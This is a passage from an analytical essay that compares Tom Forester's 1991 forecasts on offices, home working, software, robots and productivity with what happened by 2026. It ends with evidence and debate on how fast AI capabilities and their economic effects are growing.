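Tenner's 1988 explanation, that people kept printing because of slow screens, vanishing files and the law, fits this history better than Forester's. All three obstacles weakened. Screens became sharper, phones and tablets made them portable, and software began saving copies automatically. In 2000 Congress gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but none required office workers to change their nature.

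The 30 years in Saffo's forecast ended in 2022. He was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, but he overstated the end point. He predicted that paper would survive the way horses survived the car, as something for hobbyists. Office printers, however, are still common.

### Working from home

Forester looked right longest about home working. In the American census, 3.0 percent of workers worked mainly at home in 1990 and 3.3 percent in 2000, even though millions of households bought computers and went online in that decade. Both figures are well below Forester's 10 percent, probably because the surveys he relied on used a looser definition. By 2019 about 7 percent of full paid working days were worked at home. In the spring of 2020, when governments closed offices to slow the spread of Covid-19, the share jumped to about 60 percent.

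Much of that increase lasted. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, report that Americans worked about 26 percent of their paid days at home in July 2026. They calculate that the lasting rise equals almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace. Their monthly online survey covers people aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year, and it counts only days with six or more hours of work. The researchers warn that the survey may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. But Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, found that most of the disagreement between several surveys disappeared once they used the same definitions. Their preferred estimate was that a quarter of paid days in 2025 were worked at home.

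The share of people who never go in is much smaller. Over the year to August 2026, Barrero and colleagues found 12 percent of full-time employees working entirely at home, 26 percent dividing the week between home and the workplace, and 62 percent working entirely on site. Forester's figure of 10 percent is close to the 12 percent, but it included very few telecommuters. The larger change is the divided week, which Forester mentioned only in passing when he noted that some professionals were taking more work home in an "electronic briefcase".

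One of the obstacles Forester named, the shortage of suitable jobs, remains. Home working is most common in finance, technology and professional services, and faster internet connections will not let nurses or bricklayers work their shifts from home. In the 2026 survey waves, people with graduate degrees worked 32.7 percent of their days at home, compared with 19.1 percent for people who had not gone beyond high school. Cramped housing, another obstacle he named, mattered less. In March 2020 families managed in the homes they already had, though often badly, with some people working at the end of a bed.

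Managers seem to have been the main obstacle to home working before the pandemic. Jobs, houses and most of the equipment changed little between 2019 and 2021, but the pandemic forced employers to try something that few had been willing to risk, and they kept much of it. Employers plan for about 1.3 to 1.5 days at home a week, and since mid-2022 those plans have been close to what people do. Nilles had seen this on a small scale in the 1980s, when corporate trials changed his own mind. The argument doesn't fully apply to 1991, because home modems could not handle a video meeting then and a pandemic would have taught managers much less.

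The evidence on psychological strain, the obstacle to which Forester gave most weight, is mostly against him. Employees who have worked at home want about half a day a week more of it than employers offer, when they should want less if loneliness and family conflict were what kept people in the office. Buckman and colleagues found that desired home working exceeded actual home working in every major demographic group. The gap was wider for people with young children, even though their rate of home working was already seven percentage points higher than other people's. Forester's own unhappy years of working at home with a young family were a poor guide to what most parents would choose, especially when the choice is two days a week rather than five. Home workers may still be lonely at times, but the survey shows that most of them think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

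Toffler had said that society would change almost beyond recognition if 10 to 20 percent of the workforce moved home by 2010 at the latest. The share that year was around 4 percent. The fully remote share has since reached 12 percent because of the pandemic, not the price of petrol. Toffler had also imagined office towers standing half empty, and Kastle Systems, a security firm that counts entry-card swipes in ten American cities, recorded office attendance at only about half its pre-pandemic level for much of 2023 and 2024. But politics and family life have changed much less than he predicted.

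### Forester's own expectations

Most of what Forester said about the office and the home, including that home banking was a flop, was a description of 1991 rather than a forecast, and it was largely accurate. But he also made a few predictions, usually in passing, and these should be checked against what happened, as he checked other people's.

Forester made his most important forecast as an assumption in a question. "If relatively few people will be working at home in years to come", he asked, would more people use computers there for shopping, banking and information? For full-time home working, the assumption held for 28 years, so it did much better than Toffler's forecast. If anyone who works some days at home is counted, it is now wrong. Forester gave no date, so his accuracy depends on when the forecast is judged, which was also a problem with the forecasters he criticised.

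Forester was right that the direct exchange of documents between computers might cut paper use but would need "some time" to become significant. He was wrong to accept that news and weather updates, share prices and flight times would have only limited appeal. People now routinely look these up on their phones. He also reported a British study in which householders showed no interest in wall-based screens or home terminals. They presumably answered honestly, but people find it hard to say whether they want something they have never used.

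Forester wrote that voting from home, or "teledemocracy", was unlikely to cure low turnout in America. Americans still do not elect presidents online, so the best test comes from Estonia, which has allowed internet voting in parliamentary elections since 2007. About half of Estonian voters used it in 2023. Turnout was between 61 and 65 percent at each of those elections, with no lasting rise as online voting spread. Forester's scepticism seems justified on this point.

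Forester's worst forecast was that software production would fall sharply and prices would keep rising unless more was done to curb copying. He expected programmers to leave for better-paid parts of the industry. The forecast could be defended on the grounds that more was done, but copying did not stop. The software producers' lobby estimated that 37 percent of the software on the world's personal computers was unlicensed in 2017. Production still grew enormously. Microsoft's yearly revenue rose from less than $2 billion in 1991 to more than $280 billion in 2025, much of it now from renting out computing power and software over the internet. Prices fell, with the official American index for consumer software dropping by more than half between 1997 and 2023, after adjustment for quality.

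Forester thought the law was of little use against software copying and that the industry's best hope was to change people's consciences. Instead, companies changed the product. They sold subscriptions, required online approval from the maker before programs would run, and kept much of the code on their own machines, where customers could use it but not copy it.

He also assumed that programmers would write less if they could not charge for each copy. On 25 August 1991, less than three weeks after the Web's announcement, a Finnish student named Linus Torvalds told another online group about Linux, an operating system he was writing as a hobby. The next year he released it under a licence that let anyone copy it for free. Linux now runs most of the world's web servers and, as the core of Android, most of its phones.

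## Automation and artificial intelligence, from the essay to 2026

Forester was most scornful about the automated factory. Analysts had confidently predicted that the United States would have at least 250,000 industrial robots by 1990, but it had only 37,000, and some of those had already gone to training centres and scrap dealers. Forester said worldwide sales had been falling since 1987, mainly because owners found robots more expensive to look after than people. Simpler equipment had not spread far either. One study found that computers controlled only 11 percent of the machine tools in American metalworking, and that 53 percent of the plants surveyed had no automated machines. Later in the address, Forester joked that "something called a human operator" had turned out to be the most flexible manufacturing system available.

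### Robots since 1990

The robots did arrive, about a quarter of a century later than forecast. The American stock passed 250,000 in the second half of the 2010s. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use worldwide in 2025 at 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. In 2025, Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots and American factories almost 38,500, slightly more than the entire American stock in 1990.

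The federation, a trade body, estimates the number of robots in use from past sales, assuming that a robot lasts about twelve years. Its total may therefore include idle machines, as the American count did in 1990. Even if many were idle, the number in use would still have grown.

Forester was right that the forecast for 1990 had failed badly. He was also broadly right about the slump, although later United Nations statistics put the peak in worldwide sales in 1990, not 1987. But sales over the next thirty years did not follow the pattern of those few bad years.

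The workerless factory is still rare. American manufacturers employed about 17 million people in 1991 and still employed more than 12 million in 2025, and imports, as well as machines, account for much of the fall. Forester noticed manufacturers giving up on total automation in favour of "steady upgrading", which fairly describes what most of them did afterwards.

The International Federation of Robotics now expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029. Brody recommended caution about any forecast from people with something to sell, and this one deserves it. In May 2026 the federation said there would be no mass adoption of humanoid robots, either as general factory helpers or in private homes, in the near or medium term. That forecast may also be self-interested, because many of the federation's members sell conventional robots.

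### The productivity paradox

Forester complained more broadly that companies had spent enormous sums on computers and that it was "hard to detect any pay-off at all". Economists called this the productivity paradox. Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, traces it to a 1987 remark by the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour worked in American business outside farming grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, but by only 1.1 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the earlier rate and in more than 60 at the later one. Yet by the late 1980s American firms were putting roughly half their capital spending into computers and telecommunications.

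Economists disagreed about the cause. Some thought the statistics missed improvements in quality and service. Others thought that computers were still too small a share of all equipment to matter, that the benefits would come later, or that managers were using the machines badly. Forester reported that the most popular explanation was a "learning curve". He added that office workers wasted the gains on constant redrafting and retraining, and he cited a survey in which 66 percent of 750 American executives said they regularly used their computers to play games. He also conceded that national averages might hide real gains in individual firms.

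The electric motor was a good historical precedent for a long delay. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared it with the computer. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did not drive half of the machinery in American factories until about 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

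Kling gives an example of the learning curve inside a company. In 1989 the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents. The head of information systems hoped that consultants in different cities would use it to pool what they knew, and thought it so powerful that nobody would need to be taught to use it. Junior consultants hardly used it. They had to charge almost every hour to a client, and firms like theirs dismissed about half of their junior staff at each of the first few reviews. Learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours, and consultants' time was billed at about $150 an hour, so a consultant would have had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the training time.

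The consultants' behaviour was sensible given how the firm paid and promoted them, though Forester might have attributed it to the human factor. The firm could have changed their behaviour by giving them an account to charge their training to. The distinction matters to any forecast because a company can rewrite its rules much faster than people can change their needs. Kling also reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms with many computers and suitable working practices were more productive than average, while firms that bought the computers without changing their practices did worse than firms with few computers.

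Productivity gains from computing had begun to appear in the national figures by the time Kling was writing. From 1995 to 2004 American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year, roughly double the rate of the previous two decades. Economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. Some of the speed-up came from factories that made chips and computers, and some from shops and wholesalers that had reorganised around them. After 2004 growth fell back to around 1.5 percent a year until the pandemic.

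Forester described the statistics of 1991 correctly and reported a good explanation for them, the learning curve. But he used the missing gains as evidence that computers had changed little, when a learning curve implies that gains will come later. The lag also made the turning point hard to see. In January 1999, more than three years into the acceleration, Kling wrote that the resolution of the paradox still lay in the future.

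### What Forester said about artificial intelligence

Forester said very little about artificial intelligence, although he had devoted a debate to it in his 1985 anthology. He opened the address by asking why people were not relaxing while machines "exhibiting 'artificial intelligence' do all the work". He listed AI among the products whose markets, according to Brody, researchers had exaggerated. He also remarked that people were beginning to think of computers as intelligent, although the analogy between conventional computers and the human brain had "long been discredited".

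Forester wrote little about artificial intelligence because of when he was writing. Companies had spent heavily in the 1980s on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and many had been disappointed. His scepticism was reasonable as a comment on that market.

The remark about the brain is a weaker argument than it looks, because a computer might do a clerk's or a mathematician's work without resembling a brain, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain but run on ordinary digital chips. Researchers had published an influential method for training such networks in 1986, five years before the address. Forester never said that machines could not do intellectual work, so events have not refuted a forecast of his, but they have made his examples a poor basis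 for such a forecast.

By 2026 people routinely used AI systems to write, translate, answer technical questions and produce software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe how quickly programming tools changed. The first widely used tool in 2022 suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. Later tools wrote and edited whole files alongside the programmer. The most recent take a task, work on it unattended and return finished changes for somebody to review.

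Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that AI progress has been rapid wherever success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers outright. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly as the models improve.

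### Do past failures tell us anything about AI?

Forecasters exaggerated robots and videotex, but the record of computing forecasts does not support the conclusion that they are probably exaggerating AI too. Albright's panel found Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts far more accurate in computing and communications than in any other field. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were getting steadily more capable and cheaper, and the falling cost let more people experiment with them, which produced further improvements.

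Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at short intervals. According to MIT Technology Review, chipmakers set their pace to keep up with that prediction, so it became partly a plan. The computing power used to train leading AI models has followed a comparable trend, growing four- to fivefold a year from 2010, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

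Albright's panel graded inventions, however, and social effects are harder to predict. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. This supports Forester's suspicion of anyone who infers social change directly from a new technology.

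In Wise's sample, predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. That gives sceptics little reason to treat "life will go on much as before" as the safer forecast.

Unlike the forecasts Forester collected, which overestimated progress, recent forecasts about AI capabilities have mostly underestimated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI model's score a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7 percent, and many thought anything over 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44 percent to 57.1 percent, but it rose to 67.5 percent.

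Some people learned from this. In the contest for 2023, the results on both tests fell near the middle of Steinhardt's predicted range. Accounts differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the least accurate forecasts came from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year.

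A larger tournament supports the second account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall, but not on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, and that models beat expectations on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, while experts had assigned 24.6 percent.

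Unlike the vendors Brody blamed for forecasts that were too high, the superforecasters had nothing to sell, but they underestimated AI progress. They may have been expecting less change than enthusiasts do, a rule that works well on most subjects. However, the tests measure what a model can do in an examination, so a forecaster who badly underestimated the MATH score could still have been right about how slowly offices would change.

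### Seventeen times the code

Demirer and his co-authors have some of the best evidence on that gap between ability and effect. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. Programmers using all three generations of tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, which are recorded batches of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, which are versions ready for people to use.

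The last comparison slightly overstates the loss. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the unattended agents cannot release software themselves, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. Excluding those agents, commits rose 140 percent, still far more than 30 percent.

The researchers explain that people remain responsible for later steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, and that extra code is a poor substitute for their time. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two inputs cannot replace each other at all. If code and human effort start out equally important at some stage and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises that stage's output by about 21 percent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only about 26 percent. Larger gains require the human work to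 speed up as well.

The use of the new software after its release is closer still to Forester's concerns. More new apps have appeared in the big app stores since 2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users have yet to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. Programming is the most advanced use of AI so far, so the figures may not apply to other work.

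These results are compatible with a repeat of the 1990s, in which the gains arrive after companies reorganise. Demirer told Eastwood that the bottlenecks reflect ways of working designed before AI, and suggested smaller teams and more people on the final stages. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found something similar about computers.

### Will AI spread slowly too?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had called AI a "normal technology" in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They meant normal as electricity and the internet are, which leaves room for very large effects. Their position resembles Forester's on the speed of change but not its scale, since they regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

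Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They complain that people who notice this usually stop there, instead of asking whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. Kapoor and colleagues treat an obstacle as something institutions could work on, whereas Forester treated it as the reason a forecast had failed.

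The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the best-known case that AI will break the older pattern. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI companies build a system that can do all the work of their best programmers. They use it to speed up their research, which produces better systems that speed up the research further. The group estimated that the first such system would make AI methods advance about five times as fast, and that its successors would speed up progress much more.

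Much of what went wrong with videotex does not apply to this argument. Home shopping needed millions of households to change their habits, but automated research needs only a few companies to adopt it, and they are already keen to use their own products. Their customers and regulators could be slow without delaying the first stage.

It still depends on AI taking over nearly every step of research. If people have to choose the problems or judge the results, the limit that Demirer and his co-authors measured would also apply to AI laboratories. If AI can do those steps, the limit disappears because the scarce human input is no longer needed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow the laboratories. The rejected research papers support the slower view for now, but they are evidence about particular models, and forecasters have recently been too pessimistic about later models.

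Effects outside the laboratory are a separate problem for the scenario. In it, governments set up special zones where AI systems direct the rapid construction of robots and factories. The scenario cites the Second World War, when the United States converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks within a few years. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would take about eight years to double. The wartime example shows that industry can move much faster, but it did so because governments ordered and paid for the change, so the example also fits the view that institutions set the pace.

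The scenario has the all-round AI programmer arriving in March 2027, though some of its authors thought it would take longer. Unlike most of the predictions Forester collected, this part of the forecast has a date.
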